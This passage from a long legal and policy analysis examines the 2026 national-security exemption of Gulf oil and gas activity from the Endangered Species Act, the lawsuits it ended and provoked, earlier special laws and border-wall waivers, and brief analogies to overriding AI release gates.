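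The evidence for lost investment was thinner. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out that Hegseth cited one trade publication article and one company's statement in a lawsuit to support the claim that regulatory uncertainty interferes with development. Oil companies were also less enthusiastic than the finding might suggest. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that neither the American Petroleum Institute, the main industry lobby, nor any individual operator seems to have asked for the exemption. The institute's public response was lukewarm. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, was more supportive and said that activist groups should not be able to use repeated lawsuits to obstruct important projects indefinitely.

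Critics also objected that the link to the military was too remote. Security exemptions in other environmental laws have usually covered the armed forces' own activities. In 2004 Congress let the Secretary of Defense exempt military readiness activities from the Marine Mammal Protection Act, and President George W. Bush exempted Navy training exercises from a coastal protection law after a court stopped them. Those decisions were controversial too, but they covered military activities. The Gulf exemption protects private companies from lawsuits that might reduce production, which might then affect the military's fuel supply.

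That objection is stronger as a criticism of policy than as a reading of section 7(j), which covers any federal action and doesn't mention military activity. A severe fuel shortage would affect national security, but it is harder to see how the finding meets President Carter's nonbinding standard of a grave and immediate threat.

### Why the ordinary route would probably have failed

An ordinary exemption application from Interior's offshore bureaus would have been late, because their 90 days to apply after the May 2025 consultation had run out in August. Even with a valid application, the bureaus would have had to persuade five committee members that no reasonable and prudent alternative existed.

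That would have been very difficult, because the National Marine Fisheries Service had already described an alternative and companies were following it. Hegseth did not claim that the companies couldn't afford the measures or couldn't produce enough oil while taking them. A week before the vote, Legal Planet had observed that one obvious alternative was for the industry to obey the limited restrictions already in place. Environmental groups appealed to the law's purpose in their complaint, quoted in Earthjustice's *Groups Sue Over Exemption of All Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*, arguing that Hegseth had shown no irreconcilable conflict between protecting species and producing oil.

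The bureaus' best argument would probably have been that an alternative isn't prudent if a court may void it at any time. But a court that found the whale's protections too weak would be asking for a better alternative, not finding that none exists. If it found the protections too strong, the alternative would become even easier to comply with.

The members could have granted the exemption anyway, as the committee did for Grayrocks despite the alternative its own staff had described. But everyone involved in Grayrocks wanted the exemption. Without the security clause, environmental groups in the Gulf case would have fought the application at a hearing, questioned the economists behind the price forecasts, and then asked a court to compare the committee's findings with the service's opinion.

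### Who decided

The best comparison is with the 1992 timber exemption, which went through the whole ordinary route.

| | Oregon timber sales, 1991–92 | Gulf oil and gas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The agency selling the timber | The Secretary of Defense, after Interior contacted his department |
| Time from request to vote | More than seven months | 18 days |
| Evidence | Weeks of testimony before a judge, public hearings and a report | A 13-page finding and an Energy Department analysis |
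| Scope | 44 named sales, of which 13 received an exemption | All federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf |
| New conditions | Stronger mitigation, at the agency's expense | None |
| Vote | 5 to 2 | 6 to 0, with members saying they had no discretion |

The way the request came about is more troubling than the speed. While Interior's bureaus were defending their drilling program in court, the department contacted the one official who could compel an exemption. That official made the finding, and the Secretary of the Interior then convened the committee and voted for the exemption. Under the ordinary process, the Secretary of Commerce would have handled an application concerning the whale, because the National Marine Fisheries Service is part of the Commerce Department. Commerce, which has no drilling program, would have had to decide whether Interior had made an honest effort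 to find an alternative.

Congress gave the power to make this finding to the Secretary of Defense, presumably because that official knows what the military needs. But the finding relies heavily on energy forecasts from the Energy Department and on claims about litigation from Interior and the oil companies. Only a few of the 103 paragraphs deal with military fuel, the subject on which Hegseth's own department had the most to contribute. There is nothing suspicious about an agency warning the Pentagon of a risk to fuel supplies, and seven weeks of work with other departments is more than a formality.

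The clause also changes the incentives for seeking an exemption. An ordinary applicant has to pay for evidence and expose it to cross-examination. Interior had to send an email and supply information, and Hegseth had to sign a finding. He could then announce on a livestream that he was protecting the country's energy supply, and nobody in the room was entitled to question him.

### What the order covers

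The committee adopted the broadest reading of the clause in its order, published as the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026). It concluded that "notwithstanding" sets aside every other provision of the Act, including the requirement for an application and the criteria for an exemption. It also decided that it didn't have to set mitigation measures, because the law requires an "exemption applicant" to pay for them and there was no applicant.

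Under that last, rather literal argument, the government does not have to pay to limit the harm because there was no application, an absence the committee had just excused. The members also argued, in case the first argument failed, that protective measures already built into the drilling program would satisfy the requirement.

The exemption covers exploration, development and production. The agencies no longer have to consult on these activities or avoid jeopardizing listed species, and killing or harming a listed animal in the course of the activities no longer violates the Act. The exemption applies to every listed species. According to NRDC, the Gulf has more than two dozen listed marine and coastal species, including sea turtles, manatees and corals.

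Kranz told Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp that the exemption is "forever." The order is slightly narrower and applies for the duration of the covered activities. The Congressional Research Service reads it as covering existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. The 2025 opinion assumes that a lease can last 40 years, so some exempt drilling could continue until about 2069, a long time for a decision based on the oil market and the lawsuits of early 2026.

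The length matters because knowledge about the whale will change. In 2022 the offshore bureaus reopened their consultation, partly because they had new information, and that consultation led to the 2025 opinion. They no longer have to reopen consultation. If a future survey finds 35 whales instead of 51, the no-jeopardy rule will not require anyone to reconsider the program.

### Whether the whale's protections survive

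Hegseth wrote that the exemption would not materially increase the risk to protected species, because the existing protective measures would remain. The committee ordered the "avoidance or minimization measures" in the program to continue. It is unclear which measures this includes.

The offshore bureaus included some protections in the program they first submitted for consultation. The National Marine Fisheries Service added the steps against vessel strikes after concluding that the program would jeopardize the whale even with the bureaus' own measures. In one passage, the committee preserved the measures described "in the agency action analyzed" by the service, which seems to mean only the bureaus' measures. In its final order, it referred more loosely to the measures described in the opinion, which could include the service's as well.

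The Congressional Research Service takes the narrower view that only the measures the bureaus required before consultation survive. If that is correct, the order keeps the protections that the National Marine Fisheries Service found inadequate and drops the ones meant to save the whale. If the broader view is correct, companies must still do everything they were doing before, which makes it even harder to argue that the protections were incompatible with producing oil.

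The exemption also leaves enforcement uncertain. Before it, a company that ignored the take statement's conditions and harmed a whale could face penalties under the Act. Now the Act doesn't prohibit the harm, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program finds it unclear whether or how anyone could use the Act to enforce the remaining measures. The offshore bureaus may still be able to enforce conditions they write into permits and leases, but only if they choose to keep those conditions.

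In April 2026, in an early use of the exemption, the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Taking and Importing Marine Mammals* (2026) renewed the rules for seismic surveys, in which ships fire airguns to map oil deposits under the seabed. The service said it did not need to consult under the Endangered Species Act because the exemption covered the surveys. It added that the rules were unchanged and would not have needed a new consultation anyway.

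The Marine Mammal Protection Act, a separate law, still applies. Under the renewed rules, survey crews must shut down their airguns when they detect a baleen whale, the group that includes Rice's whale, within 1,500 meters in a deep survey. Their vessels must normally stay at least 500 meters from one. The rules apply only to surveys, not to the supply ships and other vessels that also serve the industry. *What ‘God Squad’ exemption?* (Stevenson, 2026) reported that three weeks after the vote, some environmentalists still didn't know which protections were in force.

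### After the vote

The exemption quickly achieved part of what Hegseth wanted. On 24 June 2026, the Maryland court dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion as moot, Farah (2026) reports in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*. Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision* that the exemption had left the court no live dispute to resolve. The court never decided whether the opinion did enough to protect the whale. Lawsuits against the exemption itself continued, and House Democrats introduced a bill to reverse it, according to Wyner (2026) in *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*.

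The same reasoning could support exemptions elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service mentions oil and gas in other regions, water supply projects and fishing, and an executive order of August 2025 had already raised the idea for the commercial space industry. All of these have some connection to national security, and in all of them a lawsuit could delay approvals or unsettle investors. If those two conditions are enough, the Secretary of Defense could exempt a large part of the American economy from the no-jeopardy rule, one industry at a time. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could prevent this by defining national security for the clause or specifying the committee's procedure.

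## What courts can review

Unless Congress narrows the security clause, only judges can limit its use, and how much they can limit it depends on what the committee leaves them to examine.

Courts reviewing an ordinary exemption have a hearing transcript, the Secretary's report and the committee's written findings. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them, lets judges set the exemption aside if the committee misread the law, skipped a required step or made a finding without substantial evidence. Substantial evidence is evidence that a reasonable person could accept as enough to support the finding.

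Suppose the committee exempts a reservoir because it finds that a city has no other source of water. If engineers testified that repairing the city's pipes would save as much water as the reservoir would supply, and nobody contradicted them, a court would probably overturn the finding. If the applicant's engineers gave plausible reasons why the repairs would fail, the court would let the committee decide whom to believe. The judges would not themselves weigh the reservoir against the species in either case.

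### Portland Audubon and the White House

Judges can also review whether the process was fair. That was the issue in *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), the main ruling on the committee before 2026. Environmental groups challenged the 1992 timber exemption in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. They wanted to investigate the alleged White House pressure on the committee's members. Apart from press reports, they had little evidence except a sworn statement by their lawyer about what unnamed officials had told him.

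The APA forbids private communications about the merits of a case between an agency's decision-makers and any "interested person outside the agency." The ban applies to formal adjudications, which an agency must decide on a record after a hearing. Judge Stephen Reinhardt, writing for the court, held that the committee's decision on an exemption is a formal adjudication. He reasoned that the Endangered Species Act gives the public access to the committee's meetings and records, and that this access would mean little if members could rely on "private conversations and secret talking points."

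Whether the ban covered the President was less obvious. The government argued that he had no more interest in the case than the general public, and that he was not outside an agency made up of his subordinates. Reinhardt rejected both arguments. A President is responsible for the whole executive branch, so he has a much greater interest in its decisions than an ordinary citizen. He is also not a member of the committee, because Congress listed its members and did not include him. On the government's view, a President could privately lobby the officials deciding almost any executive branch case. The court applied the ban to White House staff as well.

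The government also argued that the ban would unconstitutionally interfere with the President's power to supervise his officials. The court disagreed, because Congress had told the members to act much like judges. In 1926, the Supreme Court had suggested that a President may not be entitled to control that sort of decision in a particular case. This part of the ruling may be vulnerable, since the Supreme Court has strengthened presidents' control over executive officials in recent years. The ruling also doesn't bind courts outside the Ninth Circuit, including those hearing the Gulf cases.

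Nobody had yet proved the contacts, so the court left the exemption in place for the time being. It ordered the committee to hold a hearing, with a specially appointed administrative law judge, to find out who had spoken to whom, what they had said and how it had affected the decision. Once the Bureau of Land Management withdrew its request, there was no exemption left to review, and no court ever ruled on the committee's findings about alternatives and benefits.

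The President can still argue for an exemption on the record, or dismiss a member who votes against it. The ruling makes private pressure riskier, because officials may later have to testify about it. But the ban applies only if there is a hearing and a record. If the security clause removes both, as the committee concluded in 2026, then arguably there is no formal adjudication and the ban doesn't apply. An administration that uses the clause this way can coordinate the result in private, as Interior and the Pentagon did for seven weeks.

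### The attempt to stop the 2026 meeting

The Center for Biological Diversity (2026), an environmental group, sued on 18 March, two days after Interior announced the meeting, and asked for an emergency order the next day. It argued that Interior Secretary Burgum had no authority to call the meeting. His lawyers replied that he was acting on Hegseth's finding, not on an application.

On 27 March, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington declined to stop the meeting. *Judge declines to halt ‘God Squad’ meeting* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that a government lawyer told him Hegseth would give more of his reasons at the meeting, so the judge had to rule before seeing them. But his main concern was jurisdiction, because the Act sends challenges to the committee's decisions to the courts of appeals, and he thought he probably had no power to hear the case. If he was right,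 opponents could do little until the committee had voted, and its order took effect the same day.

### What the challengers claim

By June 2026, seven challenges to the exemption were pending, three of them in Contreras's court. The Center for Biological Diversity rewrote its complaint on the day of the vote. According to Bloomberg Law's *Group Asks Court to Reverse ‘God Squad’ Exemption for Gulf Oil* (2026), the group argued that the existence of lawsuits is not a rational basis for a security exemption, because the same reasoning would apply to any lawsuit.

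NRDC sued the next day. It claims that Hegseth's finding was arbitrary, that the committee acted unlawfully in carrying it out, and that the committee should have prepared an environmental impact statement, the detailed study that federal law requires before major federal actions. The last claim may fail because the Endangered Species Act excuses the committee from preparing a new statement if an existing one covers the effects on listed species, and Interior had published a statement on Gulf drilling in August 2025.

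The third suit comes from Healthy Gulf, the Sierra Club and two other groups. Healthy Gulf's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) disputes that the six officials were a properly constituted committee. It also uses Interior's own statements against the government. On 1 April, the day after the vote, Interior reported that Gulf oil production had been higher than in any previous year. The groups say Interior and the oil industry had both recently told federal courts that the existing system gave companies enough certainty to operate.

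### The fight over which court

Under the Act, a court of appeals reviews any committee decision made "under subsection (h)". That subsection sets out the findings and vote required for an ordinary exemption, and the security clause is in subsection (j). NRDC argues that the members acted under (j), without the hearing or findings that (h) requires, so a district court should hear the case under the APA, as is usual for challenges to agency decisions.

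The Justice Department's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) answers that the Act creates only one kind of exemption, the one in (h), and that a security finding is a step toward it. The committee's order cites (h), but that is weak evidence because the members wrote the order. The government's argument about deadlines is better. Congress allowed 90 days to challenge a committee decision, while the usual limit for suing an agency is six years. It would be odd for Congress to want a quick, single review of ordinary exemptions but leave security exemptions open to challenge for years.

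Both sides take awkward positions on subsection (h). The government treats the exemption as an (h) decision when arguing about which court should hear the case, but not when arguing about whether the members had to make (h)'s findings or set mitigation. NRDC says the exemption was not an (h) decision, but also complains that the members ignored (h)'s requirements. If the government wins the argument over which court has jurisdiction, it may have more trouble explaining to a court of appeals why the rest of (h) does not apply.

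The committee and NRDC also disagreed about which court of appeals had jurisdiction. The committee wrote in its order that only the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover the Gulf states, could hear a challenge. NRDC pointed out that the Act sends a case to the D.C. Circuit when the project lies outside every circuit, and argued that offshore drilling does. On 3 April it filed a backup petition there, in case the district court refused to hear its case.

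Ten days later the American Energy Association, an industry group, filed its own petition in the Fifth Circuit, which many lawyers consider the most conservative federal appeals court. The challenge is strange because the exemption helps the industry, and the group may mainly have wanted to move the case out of Washington. If an agency receives petitions from different circuits within ten days of issuing an order, a judicial panel picks one of the courts at random. The petition therefore gave the Fifth Circuit an even chance of getting the case, and the panel picked it on 17 April.

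The environmental groups argued that the ten days had begun on 31 March, when the members signed the order. That would have made the industry's petition three days late and kept the case in Washington. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation called the question "something of a close call" in its *Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration of Consolidation Order*. It ruled on 5 June that the ten-day period had started with publication on 3 April, which meant the petition had arrived on the last possible day.

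The government then asked Contreras to dismiss NRDC's suit, partly because NRDC was now suing over the same exemption in two courts. When NRDC filed its opposition on 14 July (NRDC 2026), the exemption had been in force for three and a half months and the parties were still arguing about which court should hear the case.

### How the exemption ended other cases

Federal courts must dismiss a case as moot if a ruling can no longer make a practical difference. In the Maryland case, the government argued that the exemption had left the 2025 biological opinion and its incidental take statement without legal force. It said Interior's bureaus no longer needed either document to approve drilling, so voiding them would achieve nothing.

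Judge Deborah Boardman agreed and dismissed the case in June. She ruled from the bench, and as of early July she had not published her reasons, according to Noe and colleagues. The case had already reached the stage where she could have decided it without a trial.

The exemption also undid a ruling against the government in Louisiana, where Judge James Cain had ordered the service to redo parts of the opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action* (2026) reports that he withdrew the order on 29 April at the government's request. Within three months, the exemption had ended one of the lawsuits that worried Hegseth and reversed the result of another.

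Neither judge had to decide whether the exemption was lawful. If another court strikes it down, the Act's requirements could return. Noe and colleagues warn that such a ruling could also affect decisions companies have already made in reliance on the exemption. The groups in Maryland would again have a live dispute, but they might have to start over.

The table gives the latest reported step in each case.

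| Case | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Biological Diversity, against the exemption | District court, Washington | Government asked for dismissal on 18 May |
| NRDC, against the exemption | District court, Washington | NRDC opposed dismissal on 14 July |
| Healthy Gulf and others, against the exemption | District court, Washington | Pending in June |
| Four petitions, from the American Energy Association, NRDC, Defenders of Wildlife and a group led by the National Wildlife Federation | Fifth Circuit | Combined; NRDC's opening brief due on 15 July |
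| W&T Offshore, an oil company | Eleventh Circuit | Company withdrew its petition on 22 May |
| Environmental groups, against the 2025 opinion | District court, Maryland | Dismissed as moot in June |
| Challenge that found the 2025 opinion too strict | District court, Louisiana | Judge withdrew the order to redo it on 29 April |
| Center for Biological Diversity, against the Fish and Wildlife Service's opinion | District court, Washington | Government asked for dismissal as moot on 23 April |

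NRDC still listed its challenge as active in October 2026. On 20 November, WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported that another case had ended. That case may be one of those in the table. None of the rulings in the table settles whether the exemption was lawful.

### How far judges may test a security finding

The government can cite precedent for deference. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that judges have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on military and national security matters unless Congress has provided otherwise. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), it removed limits on Navy sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect whales, relying heavily on senior officers' judgment about the training the fleet needed. The case for deference is in one respect stronger under the security clause, because Congress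 specifically gave the decision to the Secretary of Defense and set no criteria. Judges are also poorly placed to decide how much imported oil the military can safely depend on.

The challengers can reply that Congress didn't make the Secretary's finding final. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the CIA director's dismissal of an employee under the APA. The law let him dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable, and the Court reasoned partly that the word "deem" made the director's own opinion the test. The security clause requires the Secretary to *find* that an exemption *is* necessary, which sounds more like a conclusion that needs support. And although the clause overrides the rest of the Endangered Species Act, the APA's ban on arbitrary decisions is in a different law.

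*Winter* is also a weaker precedent for the Gulf exemption than it first appears, because the officers in that case were describing how to train sailors to find submarines, while Hegseth's finding depends largely on a prediction about what courts will do. Judges know at least as much about that as the Pentagon does. A court could accept all his figures on oil prices and military fuel and still ask why he thought a shutdown was likely enough to make the exemption necessary.

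Judges would probably defer to the government most on how bad a shutdown would be and least on what "necessary" means, since interpreting statutes is their job. Hegseth's argument about a shutdown would therefore have a reasonable chance, but his claims that milder court orders or nervous investors also threaten national security look much weaker. Legal Planet's *Challenging Hegseth's National Security Gambit* calls challenging the government on national security "difficult but not impossible," which seems right.

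In December 2025 the Interior Department suspended work on five offshore wind farms along the East Coast, citing classified Pentagon reports about national security risks. By early February, judges had let construction resume on all five. At Vineyard Wind, one of the five, the government had let finished turbines keep running while it stopped work on the rest, which was hard to reconcile with a worry that turbines interfere with radar.

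The government did better against the AI company Anthropic, which had asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

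With the Gulf exemption, as with the wind farms, the government's conduct fits poorly with its stated fear, since it was approving new wells and reporting record production. But as in the Anthropic appeal, the government is relying on a power that Congress created specifically for security risks.

### Making an override reviewable

To review an override of an AI release gate, a court first needs a record made before the decision. If a minister waives a failed safety test, that record must include the test results, the minister's reasons and any private messages from the developer that influenced the waiver. The court also needs a standard specific enough to compare with that evidence. A judge can check the claim that "no safer model can do this job" much more easily than the claim that a release is "necessary for national security."

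Someone must also be entitled to sue. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that people could not sue when they said only that they hoped to return abroad someday to see endangered animals. Federal courts require a concrete injury, which is why Healthy Gulf's complaint describes a member who runs dolphin-watching cruises, and one of NRDC's describes a diver who monitors sea turtles. A member of the public facing a tiny added risk from an AI model might not qualify. A rival developer whose own model is still blocked by the gate probably would, but it would be suing to protect its business and might drop the case once it got its own waiver.

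Even a strong legal challenge does little good if the ruling comes too late. In August 2026, with the Gulf lawsuits unresolved, Interior offered another 81.2 million acres of the Gulf for oil leases, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Third Gulf Oil Lease Sale Held Without Environmental Review* (2026). A court could still stop much of the drilling before it happens, but it could do very little about an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded. An AI law could address this by naming one court in advance and delaying every override for, say, 30 days so that the court can rule first. That may be too long in a real emergency, but the judge should decide whether to shorten the wait, because an official who wants the override will nearly always think it urgent.

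## Getting round the committee by changing or waiving the law

A project can sometimes get past the Endangered Species Act's no-jeopardy rule without the committee. Congress can pass a law exempting a single project, an official may be able to waive the Act under another statute, or the government can rewrite the rule so that it no longer covers the project. All three have happened, and the committee's three exemptions are a small share of the projects that went ahead despite the Act.

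### Tellico, eight months later

The committee refused to exempt the Tellico Dam on 23 January 1979. On 18 June, Representative John Duncan of Tennessee offered an amendment to the annual bill funding federal energy and water projects. The amendment ordered TVA to finish and operate the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. House rules let any member object to a change of policy in a spending bill. But few members were on the floor, Duncan had the reading cut short, and the House adopted the amendment by voice vote in under a minute.

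In July the Senate voted 53 to 45 to strike the Tellico amendment. The House insisted on keeping it, and on 10 September the Senate gave way by 48 votes to 44. President Carter signed the bill on 25 September and said he regretted the Tellico provision.

The words "any other law" overrode other legal protections as well as the committee's refusal. Cherokee plaintiffs sued to stop the reservoir from flooding burial grounds and sacred places, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 1980. The snail darter did better than anyone had forecast. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river before the gates closed, and from 1980 other biologists found previously unknown populations. The Fish and Wildlife Service removed the species from the protected list in 2022. Congress knew about the transplanted fish when it voted, but not about the other populations, so it accepted a much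 larger risk of extinction than the outcome suggests.

### Telescopes and timber

Congress passed the next special law without anyone first asking the committee for an exemption. The University of Arizona wanted to build telescopes on Mount Graham, in a national forest that is the only home of the Mount Graham red squirrel. The government listed the squirrel as endangered in 1987. In July 1988 the Fish and Wildlife Service found that the university's full plan would jeopardize the squirrel, but offered an alternative that allowed three telescopes with conditions. That November, Congress declared in the Arizona-Idaho Conservation Act that the first three telescopes satisfied the no-jeopardy rule as long as the university followed this alternative.

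A project that adopts an acceptable alternative can go ahead anyway, so the law's main effect was to remove the chance to challenge the alternative in court. That mattered because in 1990 the General Accounting Office told Congress that biological studies did not support the alternative and that the service had included it partly for nonbiological reasons. Opponents sued over the first three telescopes and lost. When the university later moved the third telescope to a different spot, a court held that the 1988 law didn't cover the new site, and in 1996 Congress passed another provision to cover it. The university and its partners built all three. The squirrel has survived, although a wildfire in 2017 left only about 35 of them.

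Congress used similar wording for timber in 1989, in a spending bill for the Interior Department. Lawsuits over the northern spotted owl were holding up logging in Oregon and Washington. The provision set timber targets, barred logging in some owl habitat, and declared that logging under its terms met the legal requirements at issue in two named lawsuits. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in 1992, reasoning that Congress had changed the law rather than told judges how to apply the old one.

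The 1989 provision overrode laws on forest management, environmental review and migratory birds. It did not override the no-jeopardy rule, because the owl wasn't yet on the protected list. It was also temporary, so it delayed the conflict without settling it. Most of the provision expired in September 1990, after the government had listed the owl. The lawsuits then resumed, and a year later the Bureau of Land Management asked the committee to exempt its 44 timber sales.

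In July 1995 Congress went further, in a bill that also paid for disaster relief and the response to the Oklahoma City bombing. President Clinton signed it after vetoing an earlier version. Its timber provision sped up "salvage" sales of dead, damaged or vulnerable trees until the end of 1996. Whatever environmental paperwork the agencies produced for a sale counted as satisfying the Endangered Species Act and several other laws. The provision also revived old sales that agencies had held back, except where a protected bird was known to be nesting. Opponents could still sue, but only within 15 days, and they could not get a preliminary order to stop the cutting. The courts read the part on old sales broadly, and loggers cut some old-growth forest that the administration had meant to protect. Clinton later asked Congress to repeal part of the law.

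### One official and the border wall

Each of those laws covered a named project or ran for a limited time, but barriers on the Mexican border have a standing override. Madsen (2023), in *History and practice of 8 U.S. Code §1103 notes, Sec. 102(c)*, traces it to 1996, when Congress itself waived the Endangered Species Act and the main law on environmental review for border barriers. In 2005, in section 102 of the REAL ID Act, Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any other law.

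The Secretary only has to determine that a waiver is necessary to build barriers and roads quickly.

| | Committee, ordinary route | Border waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | At least five of seven members | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What they must find | No reasonable alternative, clearly greater benefits, regional or national significance | The waiver is necessary for fast construction |
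| Laws set aside | The no-jeopardy rule and the ban on take | Any the Secretary chooses |
| Measures to limit the harm | Compulsory | Not a condition of the waiver |
| Court review | A federal appeals court checks the findings against the record | Constitutional claims only, with no appeal except to the Supreme Court |

Nobody has published a full count of the waivers, but there have been at least eleven. Defenders of Wildlife counted ten under George W. Bush and in the earlier part of Trump's first term. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports that in October 2023 President Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, waived 26 federal statutes for 20 miles of barriers, while saying that a border wall "is not the answer."

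Waivers then became much more frequent. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *DHS issues waiver for border wall in Texas* (2025) describes a waiver announced on 26 August 2025 as the seventh signed by Secretary Kristi Noem. inewsource (2025), a San Diego news site, reported one for California in September. *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall*, from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), lists nine more that took effect on 15 October. The Department of Homeland Security (2025) issued another on 27 October and one for Arizona on 19 November (*Determination Pursuant to Section 102*, 2025). Four followed in December. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists one for Laredo and one for California, while AILA and PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes federal rules, record two for other parts of Texas. In 2026 the department issued three for the Big Bend region of Texas.

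| Period | Waivers found |
|---|---|
| Bush and early in Trump's first term | 10 |
| Biden | 1 |
| 2025 | 23 |
| 2026, Big Bend | 3 |
| Total | 37 |

The true total is higher, because the first row stops early and the department issued more waivers in 2020. But the nine waivers of 15 October 2025 set aside laws on how the department awards contracts, so they don't belong in a comparison with the committee. That leaves at least 28 waivers, which normally cover the Endangered Species Act along with other environmental laws, against three exemptions from the committee. These vary in scope, as one waiver may cover five miles of wall and another a whole region, while the Gulf exemption covers an entire industry. Even so, the department has acted far more often, issuing a waiver of this kind about once a month since April 2025, while the committee has granted an exemption about once every 16 years.

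Easily issued waivers also stopped being exceptional. A book extract in the Texas Observer notes that the government built nearly all the existing border barriers outside the laws that govern other federal projects. A lack of money has slowed the wall more than the law has. Sivaraman (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Border Wall Strategy*, writes that construction stalled in many places in Trump's first term because Congress provided too little money and opponents sued over the use of other funds. In 2025 Congress appropriated $46.5 billion for the wall.

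### What was left for a court in Big Bend

The law authorizes barriers only in "areas of high illegal entry," and opponents argued that Big Bend isn't one. The region has the lowest rate of migrant apprehensions on the southern border, according to the Associated Press's *Supreme Court clears the way for border wall construction* (2026). The Department of Justice answered in its *Application for a Stay of the Injunction* (2026) that agents caught more than 89,000 people there between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, and that a gap of over 300 miles would attract smugglers as other routes closed. Both points may be true, so whether Big Bend qualifies depends on how someone decides to define "high."

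On 2 October 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled for the opponents and halted construction. She relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to use a power of great importance. She could hear only constitutional claims, so she treated this as one. The Supreme Court put her order on hold on 9 November. In *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church* (2026), the majority held that a claim that the Secretary exceeded the statute is not a constitutional claim, whatever its label, so the judge probably had no power to hear it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. The case continues, but unless the opponents win on another argument, the Secretary alone decides whether an area has high illegal entry.

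The Center for Biological Diversity's *Plaintiffs’ Emergency Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order or Preliminary Injunction* (2026) also makes more directly constitutional arguments, including that Congress has given away its power to make law and that two of the waivers amount to repealing statutes without a vote. Courts have seldom struck down a law for giving away Congress's lawmaking power.

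The administration also used this power against opponents who did have a law on their side. In June 2026 a development district in the town of Presidio filed a second Big Bend lawsuit, this one over plans to alter a levee. It argued that the border agencies had not coordinated with other parts of government as a federal law required, and that deadly flooding could result. Cantrell (2026), in *Trump admin responds to border wall lawsuit by waiving a law*, reports that two weeks later the administration waived that law for the project. This power goes further than the security clause in the Endangered Species Act, which allows exemptions only from that Act, and Congress didn't expressly bar courts from reviewing the Secretary of Defense's finding under that clause.

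### Changing the rule itself

A government can also narrow what a law covers by changing the regulations that define its terms. The wildlife agencies define many of the terms in the Endangered Species Act, and they can change a definition after public notice and comment, without a vote in Congress.

In July 2026 the Trump administration completed one such change, narrowing what counts as "harm" to a protected animal. For decades the definition had included habitat damage that kills or injures wildlife. According to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026), the new definition could allow more development where protected species live. The change affects the ban on take, but the no-jeopardy rule still separately protects critical habitat.

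Four other proposals, from November 2025, were still pending that month. They would largely restore rules from Trump's first term, make it easier to consider economic effects, and end automatic full protection for species listed only as threatened. The most important proposal for projects that might need an exemption would bring back a narrower definition of the effects that a wildlife agency considers when it judges, during consultation, whether a project causes jeopardy.

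A small change to a definition could free more projects from the rule than the committee ever has. The Fish and Wildlife Service found jeopardy in 350 consultations between 1987 and 1991, and those findings led to a single exemption, which the committee granted in 1992. If, for illustration, a narrower definition had turned a tenth of the findings into clearances, 35 projects would have escaped the rule without an exemption. An agency may have good scientific reasons to change a definition. AI developers whose release gates are their own published safety frameworks can make such changes more easily, since they need only rewrite the document.

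Congress has also been considering changes to the Act. H.R. 1897, a House bill, would add more economic considerations to the law. NRDC's *Congress Set to Vote on Gutting Endangered Species Protections* says it would also widen the legal basis for exemptions like the one in the Gulf. The bill's sponsors hoped for a vote on 22 April 2026 but could not find enough support. A Senate bill would change consultation for energy and infrastructure projects. Law360's *Species Protections May Differ By State Under Senate Bill* warns that this bill could make protections differ between states, and that parts of it might even slow development.

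An earlier bill, proposed in 2023 by Representative Garret Graves of Louisiana, targeted the Gulf directly. It would have kept the 2020 biological opinion on oil and gas in force and required the wildlife agency to complete additional steps before it could protect Rice's whale further, according to Earthjustice's *House Republican Legislation Would Gut Protections for Critically Endangered Gulf of Mexico*. The bill would have spared the industry much of the litigation that Defense Secretary Hegseth later gave as his reason for the Gulf exemption. Supporters of drilling in the Gulf tried legislation before the administration used the security clause, which required far fewer people to agree.

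### Using the same power to restore the rule

Congress can also overrule the committee by revoking an exemption it has granted. On 21 May 2026 Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the Protect Gulf Life Act, which would cancel the Gulf exemption. Oceana's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Restore Endangered Species Protections in Gulf of Mexico* (2026) reports that the bill would also bar the committee from revisiting the issue for three years. In its summary, Beyer's office calls this a temporary ban on reissuing the exemption, so a later Secretary of Defense could presumably make the same finding once the ban expired.

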